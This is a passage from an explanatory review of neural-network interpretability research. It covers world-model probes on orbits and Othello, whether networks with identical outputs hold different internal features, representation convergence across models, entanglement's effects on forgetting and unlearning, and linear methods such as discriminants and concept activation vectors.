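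For a tiny example, take a counter that starts at position 1 on a line. The moves "right" and "right, right, left" both bring it to position 2, while "right, right" brings it to position 3. Suppose that four fine-tuned copies make these predictions:

| Moves | Final position | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| right, right, left | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
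| right, right | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Three of the four copies give the same prediction for the two sequences that end at position 2, so R-IB is 0.75. When each of those sequences is compared with the one that ends at position 3, the predictions match in three copies for one and two copies for the other. That is five matches out of eight, so D-IB is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. A perfect learner would score 1 on R-IB but only about 0.5 on D-IB, because two coin flips match half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

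The states of planets are continuous, so the version for orbits uses numerical labels that are simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities. It compares the network's predictions for pairs of inputs with those of a model that works from the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

### Positions on a line and boards in Othello

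The researchers also tested five kinds of network on two simpler worlds. In the first, a counter on a line of five positions (a lattice) moves left, moves right or stays put at random. The second was the board game Othello, in which two players place tiles on an eight-by-eight board and the network receives only the list of moves. The networks were transformers, RNNs, LSTMs, Mamba and Mamba-2. RNNs and LSTMs are older designs that read a sequence one item at a time while updating a running summary, and Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that work similarly.

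All the networks had learned to predict the next move. Their top prediction was legal every time on the line and at least 99.2% of the time in Othello. Their scores on the inductive bias probe were much less impressive:

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
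| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Vafa and colleagues propose that the networks group states by which moves are legal next. Two different Othello boards can allow the same moves, and training on moves does little to make a network separate them. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones, and the other networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards often had wrong tiles but still implied the right legal moves.

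It is less clear how much the scores reveal about what a network has learned. On Othello, a transformer with random weights, fine-tuned on the same coin-flip labels, scored 0.71 on R-IB, matching the trained one, and 0.84 on D-IB, beating it. Yet when the new task was to say which player had more tiles, the trained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy and the untrained one 75.4%. Vafa and colleagues report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between a ratio of the two scores and success at three such tasks, but these are absolute values, and the correlations calculated from their published results are negative. For example, an untrained RNN had the highest ratio and did worst at judging who held more edge squares. Training on games had clearly given the networks useful features of the board, even if fine-tuning on coin-flip labels did not reveal them.

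Other researchers have looked for the board in the activations. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) recounts earlier work showing that a transformer with 25 million weights represents the board linearly and uses it to predict legal moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them had learned the board's layout, with up to 99% accuracy. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a weaker link between the board and the moves. A probe could read the board, but misleading the probe was not an effective way to provoke illegal moves. The activation changes that affected the probe's output were also almost at right angles to those that affected the next move. So a network can represent the board without relying on it much, and without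 treating two move sequences that lead to the same board as equivalent when it learns something new.

### Force in a short context, ellipses in a long one

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit failure to the tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts training with its own random vector, so the vectors of adjacent bins are initially no more alike than those of distant bins. To test whether training had put the bins in order, the researchers fitted a linear probe to these vectors in the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. The R² was only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network cannot reliably compute a distance, let alone a force, from positions this imprecise.

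They measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D, using simple waves in place of orbits. Across small networks the relation was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much training data to keep the map equally good.

The alternative was to give the network continuous coordinates instead of tokens. At first, small errors accumulated from step to step, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off. Adding random noise to the input positions during training made the network much more robust. With the right amount of noise, it predicted better than the best token-based network at every training set size.

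This repaired the map, but a precise representation of force appeared only when the researchers also shortened the context, the number of past positions available to the network. Newton's law needs just two. If **r** is the position, **a** the acceleration and Δt a short time step, then

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + **a**(t)Δt²

Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths. They probed each network for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse, which are the lengths of its two axes and a vector that encodes its orientation and elongation.

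| Context | Force, R² | Ellipse, R² | Error when continuing an orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | larger |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | smaller |

Networks with intermediate contexts fell in between. The better predictor therefore represented force less well, and anyone choosing between these networks by prediction error would have rejected the more Newtonian one.

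The probes show only that the force can be decoded, and this may be partly automatic. Rearranging the equation above gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions. Any layer that linearly encodes the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next one must therefore also encode the acceleration, at least approximately. The star's mass was the same in all these simulations, so acceleration and force are equivalent here. The strength of the force is not a weighted sum of positions, so its high R² in the two-position network is more informative.

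### Did fine-tuning erase the force?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, dispute that the original kind of network lacked a representation of the force before fine-tuning. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained transformer unchanged and used a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 sets of orbits from outside the training range, the correlation between the predicted and true force was 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. After they fine-tuned the whole network, as Vafa and colleagues did, the correlation was 0.05. In the units that fine-tuning changed most, the encoding of speed and distance weakened, but the encoding of mass did not.

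Internò and colleagues blame narrow data, since every star in their fine-tuning set had the same mass. This explanation fits the solar-system test. But Vafa and colleagues describe stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses in the simulated systems behind the five formulas, so a single star mass cannot explain those formulas.

The unchanged network did not encode Newton's law in full either. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, far below the 0.999 of the two-position network. The correlation for Venus was only about 0.4. The best formula that symbolic regression found for the probe's output was 0.1/r² plus a leftover term of sines. The 1/r² term is also less of a discovery because Internò and colleagues had trained the probe on the true forces.

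Fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction. The same researchers studied networks that simulate a supernova inaccurately. A linear probe on the unchanged activations barely recovered the explosion's internal energy, with correlations of about 0.2 at best. Fine-tuning a whole network raised the correlation to 0.71. The network had learned about the energy during the test, so the higher correlation was not evidence that it had represented the energy before.

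### Is the ellipse a worse thing to have learned?

For one planet bound to one star, Newton's law implies that the orbit is exactly an ellipse. Conversely, the ellipse and Kepler's rule for the planet's speed along it together imply an acceleration proportional to 1/r². Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time without computing a force at each step. The ellipse can therefore be called the law behind those data as reasonably as the force can.

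Fitting an ellipse also makes better use of noisy observations. Suppose each recorded position is off by 0.01, in units where the planet's speed is 1. A velocity estimated from two positions 0.2 time units apart is then off by about √2 × 0.01/0.2 ≈ 0.07, or 7%, and the error carries over into every later step. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of the noise. Liu and colleagues attribute the better predictions with longer contexts to this robustness.

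Knowing the force becomes more useful when conditions change. If a second star passes by or a spacecraft fires its engine, the path is no longer an ellipse, but we can still predict it by adding the new force to the old one. Liu and colleagues speculate that only networks that represent the mechanism can handle such unfamiliar cases. If they are right, learning the ellipse is better for predicting undisturbed orbits but worse for most other purposes. Training only on undisturbed orbits does not favor learning the force over the ellipse.

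Models with similar prediction error on the same task can also differ in how well they capture its physics. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) compares models of a damped pendulum that predicted its angle almost equally well. The model with energy built into its dynamics had 5.9 times less error in its energy balance. For a double pendulum, however, the model without this built-in structure tracked changes in energy better.

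A model can generate a wrong video and still have learned the relevant physical law, because a law alone is not enough to produce motion. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that video models trained only to predict pixels reproduce physical laws to varying degrees.

### What a probe for force presupposes

To train a probe for force, a researcher needs the correct force for every example. Liu and colleagues could calculate it because they knew Newton's law. They acknowledge that a researcher must know in advance what to probe for, which limits the method's use for discovering unknown laws.

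The researcher has to know which quantity to probe for, but not its formula. Three successive positions are enough to estimate the acceleration, so an astronomer who had never heard of the inverse-square law could have trained much the same probe, but only after suspecting that acceleration mattered. If Liu and colleagues had probed only for force, they would have found an R² of about 0.9 in the 100-position network and missed that it encoded the ellipse almost perfectly.

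Other tests also require researchers to specify the states or law in advance. The inductive bias probe needs a proposed set of states. *LAWFUL* (2026) presents a test of whether a transformer uses the Doppler relation between an object's speed and a shift in frequency, and the test takes that relation as given.

A linear probe also assumes that the representation has a particular form. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, in work published by Meta, found that video models encode the direction of motion in a circular pattern spread over many dimensions. To change the direction of motion that a probe read out, they had to alter dozens of independent directions in activation space together. They argue that these models represent enough to make physical predictions but do not keep compact variables like those in a physics engine, the software that simulates motion in games. A search for one direction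 per physical quantity could miss a representation of this kind.

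## Do two networks that generate the same output contain the same features?

In the orbit experiments, a network could predict positions well while representing mainly the force or mainly the ellipse. Networks can differ in what they represent even if their outputs match exactly, and the proof for the simplest kind of network is a few lines long.

### A proof with two small matrices

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input **x** by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden activations **h**, and multiplies these by W₂ to get the output **y**:

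**h** = W₁**x**, **y** = W₂**h** = W₂W₁**x**

Take any invertible matrix A, which means that another matrix, A⁻¹, exactly undoes its effect. Replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹. The hidden activations change from **h** to A**h**, but the output stays the same for every input:

**y** = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)**x** = W₂W₁**x**

Here is an example in which A has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2):

| | Original network | Altered network |
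|---|---|---|
| Rows of the first matrix | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) and (1, 2) |
| Hidden activations for the input (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (4, 5) |
| Rows of the second matrix | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1, 0) and (3, −2) |
| Output | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |

Each hidden unit of the original network copies one input, while both units of the altered network mix the two. A linear probe can still recover the first input from the altered network, as 2 × 4 − 5 = 3. So A doesn't affect what a linear probe can decode, but it changes what each unit responds to and how similar the representations of two inputs are. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles in the original network but about 18 degrees apart in the altered one, which represents them as (1, 1) and (1, 2).

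If there is a nonlinear step between the layers, most choices of A would change the output. We can still reorder the units without changing it. With the common nonlinearity ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, we can also double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. These changes only relabel or rescale features, but a network with spare units can differ in more important ways, for example by computing a pattern in one unit and cancelling it in another. Where two linear steps follow each other directly, any invertible A still leaves the output unchanged.

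In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out all the lowest-error solutions of two-layer linear networks. Some had almost arbitrary hidden activations, unrelated to the structure of the task. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights ruled these out, but requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noisy inputs did not.

The example above suggests why. If we add a random error with variance s² to each weight of the second matrix, the variance of each output is (3² + 1²)s² = 10s² in the original network and (4² + 5²)s² = 41s² in the altered one. If a network has to tolerate imprecise weights, fewer of the possible representations will work.

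### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares nonlinear networks that draw the same picture. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors chose the ones they liked from 15 pictures at a time, and the site produced mutated offspring. They could also continue from pictures that others had published.

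Each picture has its own small network. The network receives a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it at every pixel draws the picture. Mutations changed the weights and sometimes added units or connections.

Researchers can draw each hidden unit in the same way, by recording its activation at every pixel position and turning the numbers into colours. For example, a unit that computes a bell curve of x appears as a vertical band with left-right symmetry. Together, the drawings show what every unit does for every input. Nobody could make such a complete set of drawings for a language model.

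Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved skull network into a standard layered form without changing its computation. They then trained the same architecture from random weights by gradient descent, the usual method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. After 100,000 steps, the trained network drew a practically identical skull. They did the same for a butterfly and an apple.

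The skull networks looked very different inside. The evolved network had only 24 distinct hidden patterns. Left-right symmetry appeared in its early layers, and separate units corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's hidden units formed an irregular patchwork, and the two sides of the skull matched only in the output.

The researchers also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight opened the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the evolved apple network, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing a weight in the trained networks usually distorted the whole picture. Even a weight that mainly changed the apple's size also changed the stem.

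Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network splits one concept into disconnected pieces, such as separate computations for the butterfly's left and right wings. It is entangled because properties that should be independent affect each other, such as the colours of the apple's stem and the background. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent properties apart.

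The matrix proof raises the objection that the trained network's features might be tidy but spread across its units. To test this, the researchers redrew the hidden layers along their principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, but the patterns became only slightly more orderly. They also changed weights together in random directions, which distorted the trained skull but still produced meaningful variations of the evolved one. Merely rotating an organised set of features would not explain this difference. Networks that used only ReLU were also disorganised.

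### Is the skull a fair test?

These networks are tiny, and Picbreeder is an unusual way to make them. Its visitors chose pictures over many generations, so a network was more likely to have descendants if small changes to its weights gave attractive variations. The weight sweeps test for this same property. Gradient descent only had to match one picture, in which the mouth never opens and the stem never moves, so its data contained no evidence that these features could vary independently.

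Gradient descent itself may not cause the disorganisation. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder had to reproduce a given picture without human guidance. The resulting networks were larger than the originals, which may be a sign that they were disorganised too. Kumar and colleagues suspect the order in which features are discovered matters. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so later features could build on that symmetry.

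Architecture also matters. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) obtained partly organised networks with gradient descent by repeatedly removing units that duplicated others and retraining the rest. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343. To score a network, they changed each weight in turn and had a vision-language model judge whether the picture still showed the object. Three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three pictures, while their method always scored above zero and did best at a particular depth for each picture. The score is crude because a weight with no visible effect also passes.

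Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too, but their evidence comes mostly from outputs. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. They infer that it used different procedures for different objects, but a single procedure that handled some words badly could produce the same mistakes. GPT-4 got both right, though they point out that it might still be fractured inside, as the trained skull network was. Asking more questions of this kind therefore can't show whether a language model is fractured.

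### Transformers and independent parts

In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), gradient descent produced much tidier networks. The training sequences came from five hidden processes running side by side. Each token stood for one of 432 combinations of the five processes' outputs, and nothing about the tokens indicated that they had parts.

To predict the next token, a network has to track how likely each hidden state is. Two processes with three states each have nine combinations of states. The probabilities of these combinations add up to 1, so tracking them jointly takes eight numbers. If the processes are independent, the network can track each one with two numbers, or four in total. For the five processes in the experiment, joint tracking takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and separate tracking takes 5 × 2 = 10.

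The transformers learned to track the processes separately. About ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their activations, compared with 135 for the joint solution. Each process had its own set of directions, at right angles to those for the other processes. Larger transformers with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results. When Shai and colleagues added dependencies between the processes, so that separate tracking lost information, the networks still started by tracking them separately and only gradually used more dimensions.

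This is good evidence that gradient descent does not always entangle independent things. But the data contained many combinations of the five processes, whereas the skull was a single example. The experiment also provides little evidence about fracture, because it did not test whether a network would reuse one computation in several contexts, as the evolved network did for the two sides of the skull.

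### Do large models converge?

If large models develop similar representations despite different training, their features may depend less on accidents of training than the skulls suggest. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes the main experiment, in which Huh compared five vision models with 11 language models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. More capable vision and language models had more similar representations.

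The comparison uses neighbours because the units of two models do not correspond. For each picture, we find the k other pictures whose activation vectors are closest to it in the vision model. We do the same for its caption in the language model, and calculate

score = (number of neighbours in common) / k

If three of the ten nearest pictures belong to the ten nearest captions, the score is 0.3. The overall score is the average over all pictures.

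Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with more data in *Back into Plato's Cave*. For one pair of models, the score with ten neighbours was 0.135 among 1,024 pictures but only 0.008 among 15 million. The lower score is still far above chance, but it means the two models shared less than one neighbour in a hundred. When the number of neighbours was set to 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable. They conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but not fine detail. They also found that recent language models that did better on reasoning tests were not more similar to the vision model.

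*From Plato to Aristotle* (by Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes at least part of the drop to the change of scale. The ten nearest of 15 million pictures are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024, so the same score becomes a stricter test. This is a fair point about the score, but the conclusion about fine detail largely holds, because scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same stricter test.

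Researchers also disagree about measures that use the similarities between all pairs of examples, not just neighbours. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that these scores can rise with model size even for unrelated representations, because wider layers have more chance similarity and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They corrected for this by randomly re-pairing the pictures and captions and measuring how much similarity was left. After the correction, most of the trend in these scores disappeared, but the agreement about neighbours remained.

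Shi and colleagues found that the trend can disappear because the correction is applied to the best-matching layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its direction, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) offers another kind of global evidence, based on the shortest set of links that connects all the examples. But in the vision-language pairs that Shi and colleagues checked, about 88% of the links that two models shared joined an example to its nearest neighbour.

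Even if every input had the same neighbours in two models, the models could still be organised differently inside. Rotating a layer's activation space preserves all distances but can change what each unit responds to. Neighbours also don't show whether a model computes a concept once or in several disconnected places.

### Training for better organisation

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to get organised networks from ordinary gradient descent. Two of them, Lehman and Stanley, had also worked on the skull study. Their "unified factored organizer" is a second network that compresses the main network's activations into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. The main network trains on

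total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the pressure. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the main network can reduce its loss by making its activations more regular. The researchers rescale the activations first, so that simply shrinking them does not help. They also train the organizer only on the activations it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it would learn to accommodate irregular patterns and the pressure would weaken.

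On the butterfly, successful runs produced hidden patterns that were more symmetric and looked more like parts of a butterfly. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. In one version, many hidden units had nearly the same pattern. Kumar and colleagues count redundancy as part of fracture, so regular patterns alone do not make a representation unified.

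The researchers then trained transformers on division modulo 97, where 1 divided by 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. There are 9,312 of these problems, and the transformers trained on half of them. On this task, a network typically learns to solve the training problems long before it can solve the others. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

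The organizer worked on either hidden units or attention weights, which determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier token. It compressed either one component's values across many problems or a layer's values for one problem. The table shows the median number of steps to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen problems, with the number of successful runs in brackets. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, also speeds up grokking.

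| What the organizer compressed | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no organizer) | 98,000 (8 of 8) | 1,255,000 (8 of 8) |
| Hidden units, one at a time | 48,000 (7 of 8) | no median (1 of 8) |
| Hidden units, one problem at a time | 31,000 (8 of 8) | 66,000 (8 of 8) |
| Attention weights, one at a time | 8,000 (8 of 8) | 11,000 (6 of 8) |
| Attention weights, one problem at a time | 13,000 (8 of 8) | 16,000 (8 of 8) |

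The best version was about 12 times faster with weight decay and 114 times faster without it, although two of its eight runs without weight decay failed. These figures count training steps and exclude the organizer's extra computation. Part of the benefit may come from compression in general. When the organizer worked on one problem at a time, even a version with fixed random weights made grokking two to three times faster with weight decay. The experiment shows that pressure towards regular activations can help a network generalise on a small, highly regular task, but language has no comparably simple rule.

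### What entanglement costs later

Two networks with the same output may also behave differently when someone trains them further. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, illustrate this with the absolute value function:

|x| = k × (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)), with k = 1

Suppose we train this network only on positive inputs, first towards a slope of 1.1 and then back to 1. Both sides depend on k, so the left side changes with the right and returns with it. In an ordinary trained network, the same updates can disturb the left side in irregular ways, and the damage can build up over repeated cycles.

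Lehman and Stanley found that hand-built networks of this kind and Picbreeder networks forgot substantially less than ordinary trained ones. Networks that had learned to copy the organised representations also forgot less. The advantage depends on the new data fitting the existing organisation, and even then a large change of slope can undo it.

The test is better at detecting entanglement than fracture. A network with separate slopes for positive and negative inputs, k₁ReLU(x) + k₂ReLU(−x), would also pass, because training on positive inputs never changes k₂.

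Entanglement may also make unlearning, the deliberate removal of knowledge from a model, harder. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) reports that unlearning methods did worse when the examples to forget and those to keep were more mixed together in activation space. That comparison varied the examples, which could differ in other ways. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) instead kept the data and methods the same and varied the model.

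They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. In every layer they reserved a small group of units for biology. During part of the training, biology articles changed only the weights of this group, and the models processed some of the other articles with the group switched off. This part made up 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training, depending on the model. The longer it was, the more the activations for biology articles differed from those for other topics.

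The researchers then made each model unlearn biology until its loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, and measured how much its loss on unrelated text had also risen. The table compares the most separated models with the ordinary one.

| Unlearning method | Damage to unrelated knowledge |
|---|---|
| Raise the loss on biology text while training on other text | about 4 times lower |
| Push the activations for biology text in random directions | about 4 times lower |
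| Push the weights away from their old values while training on other text | about 1.3 times lower, within overlapping error ranges |

This is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement makes unlearning more damaging. However, the special training also concentrated biology in a few weights, and that could have helped by itself. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. They also use "entanglement" differently from Kumar and colleagues, measuring how much the activations for two topics overlap in the final layer rather than whether changing one weight affects several things.

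### Features inside image generators

Studies of image generators have found internal structure that scores such as FID do not measure. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) examined generators trained to produce images that a second network could not tell from real ones. It compared where each unit was active with where objects such as trees and doors appeared in the generated image, and found that some units matched particular kinds of object. Switching off the units for trees removed trees from the scene, which showed that the generator used those units to produce trees. Other units caused visible flaws, and switching them off improved the images. FID can measure such an improvement, but it can't identify the units responsible.

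*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) studied Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Linear probes on its activations could estimate how far away each part of the scene was, although the model had trained on flat images without depth labels. This information appeared in early steps, when the picture still looked like noise. Changing the activations that encoded the layout changed the final image.

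Generators can therefore have features that are both meaningful and easy to control. Kumar and colleagues accept this, but point out that such studies usually vary a generator's inputs or activations, while their own work varied its weights. Easy-to-control directions in activation space do not show that a generator computes each regularity only once.

Unlearning experiments reveal some of the entanglement. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) describes attempts to remove single concepts from text-to-image diffusion models. Removing "horse" thoroughly also made pictures of donkeys and zebras visibly worse. For one method, the score for how well another concept survived was 31.96 for castles, which were weakly entangled with the erased concept, but 1.81 for dogs, which were strongly entangled with it.

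## How are the features that separate two classes found?

A researcher runs examples of both classes through the trained network and records the activations of one layer, which gives a cloud of points in activation space for each class. The simplest methods look for a direction that separates the two clouds. More complex methods break the activations into many candidate features and look for those that differ between the classes.

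### From the mean difference to logistic regression

Suppose we want to separate waterbirds from landbirds in a layer with two units. The average activations are (3, 1) for waterbirds and (1, 0) for landbirds. Within each class, the variance is 4 for unit 1 and 0.25 for unit 2, and the two units' activations are uncorrelated.

The simplest candidate for a separating direction is the difference of the class means:

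w = m₁ − m₂ = (3, 1) − (1, 0) = (2, 1)

Each image then gets the score 2a₁ + a₂. The average score is 7 for waterbirds and 2 for landbirds, so we can put the threshold halfway between them, at 4.5.

This direction gives unit 1 twice the weight of unit 2 because its class means are twice as far apart. But unit 1 also varies much more within each class. Ronald Fisher's linear discriminant takes this into account by choosing the w with the largest ratio

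J(w) = (w·m₁ − w·m₂)² / (variance of w·a within a class)

The solution is w = Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₂), where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix and m₁ and m₂ are the class means. When the units are uncorrelated, this divides each unit's difference in means by its within-class variance, which gives (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4).

If the activations follow normal distributions and the classes are equally common, a threshold halfway between the two class means gives an accuracy of Φ(√J / 2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

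| Direction | Gap between class means | Standard deviation within a class | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 alone | 2 | 2 | 1 | 69% |
| Unit 2 alone | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 84% |
| Mean difference (2, 1) | 5 | 4.03 | 1.54 | 73% |
| Discriminant (0.5, 4) | 5 | 2.24 | 5 | 87% |

Unit 1 has the larger gap but separates the classes less well. The mean difference does worse than unit 2 alone because it gives most of the weight to unit 1, which is noisier. Its accuracy also depends on the scale of the units. If we halved unit 1's activations and doubled unit 2's, both variances would be 1, the mean difference would be (1, 2), and its accuracy would be 87%. The discriminant's accuracy would stay the same.

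However, the discriminant needs much more data. For a layer with 8,192 units, Σ has about 34 million distinct entries, and a few thousand examples are not enough to estimate them. Researchers therefore simplify Σ or use the mean difference instead, which requires only two averages.

Logistic regression avoids estimating Σ. It models the probability of a class directly,

p(waterbird) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b)))

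and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. In our example, with enough data, it arrives at the discriminant's direction, (0.5, 4), with b = −3. An image with activations (0, 0.9) then has w·a + b = 0.6, which is a 65% probability of a waterbird. The mean difference would call the same image a landbird, since its score of 0.9 is far below 4.5. When the activations don't follow normal distributions, logistic regression and the discriminant can give different directions.

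Most linear probes are logistic regressions. If a layer has more units than there are training examples, some direction will almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights, reduce the number of units, and test the direction on new examples.

### Concept activation vectors

The two sets of examples need not be classes that the network learned to distinguish. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which researchers can use to test whether a network's answer depends on a concept they choose. For the concept of water, we collect pictures of water and some random pictures, record the network's activations for each picture, and fit a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction of its weights, v, is the concept activation vector.

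We then measure how the network's score for a class, f, changes with a small move along v:

S = ∇f(a)·v

The gradient ∇f(a) lists how fast the score changes with each activation. Suppose v is (0, 1), so unit 2 encodes water, and the network scores waterbirds with the discriminant, 0.5a₁ + 4a₂. The gradient is then (0.5, 4), and S is 0.5 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4. An equal step along unit 1 would change the score by only 0.5, so the waterbird score depends heavily on water.

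In a deep network the gradient varies between images, so researchers usually report the share of a class's images for which S is positive. They compare this share with the results for vectors fitted to random pictures. The share ignores the size of the effect. In our example it would be 100% for both units, although one has eight times the effect of the other. The vector also depends on the pictures chosen to fit it, so if the water in all of them is blue, v may encode blue rather than water.

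A good direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction in which activations move when the concept appears. The discriminant, (0.5, 4), is best for detecting waterbirds, but adding the mean difference, (2, 1), turns an average landbird's activations into those of an average waterbird.

### How separation grows through the layers

Researchers can repeat these measurements at every layer. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a logistic regression to the activations after each block of layers in ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes an image belonged to. The error on validation images was 99% for the raw pixels, 94% after the first block, 76% after the seventh and 31% after the last. It rose only once, by one percentage point.

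Later layers convert the information about the image in earlier layers into a form that a linear classifier can use, but they can't add to it. Some of this conversion happens without training. Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% to 2% through the layers of a small MNIST network with random weights. A successful probe on a trained network should therefore be compared with one on an untrained network.

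A linear step cannot make classes linearly separable if they weren't already. If a direction w separates the classes after multiplication by a matrix M, then Mᵀw already separated them before it. The linear step can still prepare the activations for the nonlinear one. For example, the absolute difference of two coordinates, |x − y|, can separate classes that no straight line can. The linear step produces x − y and y − x, and after ReLU these add up to |x − y|.

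Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, use pairs of opposite values like these to construct layers that provably improve separation. They measure separation by placing a flat boundary so that one side contains every example of one class and as few examples of the other as possible. The score is 1 minus the ratio of other-class examples on that side to the total number of examples in the first class. In one controlled test, a single nonlinear step raised the score from 0.6 to 0.975. Nonlinear steps can also undo separation, as when ReLU merges two classes that differ only in negative values.

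A layer can increase J by moving the class means apart or by reducing the spread within classes. Zarka et al. prove in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* that ReLU can move the means apart under certain conditions. Soft thresholding, which shrinks activations towards zero and sets small ones to zero, can reduce the spread within classes.

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, proposed a simple rule for the combined effect. They measured the "separation fuzziness" of each layer,

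D = Tr(S_w S_b⁺)

where S_w is the covariance of the examples around their class means, S_b is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which plays the part of division. A small D means compact, well-separated classes. In fully trained networks, each layer multiplied D by roughly the same factor:

D after l layers ≈ ρˡ × D of the input

For a 20-layer network trained on pictures of clothing, ρ was 0.818, so the fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers. The pattern appeared only after long training and was less clear in deeper residual networks.

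Fuzziness can change while linear separability stays the same. For our birds, halving unit 1's activations and doubling unit 2's lowers D from 2.6 to 0.8, although this makes no new boundary possible. He and Su report that their law disappears without batch normalisation, a step that rescales each unit's activations, so scale may be part of the explanation. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) finds that networks with only linear layers also compress each class at a geometric rate.

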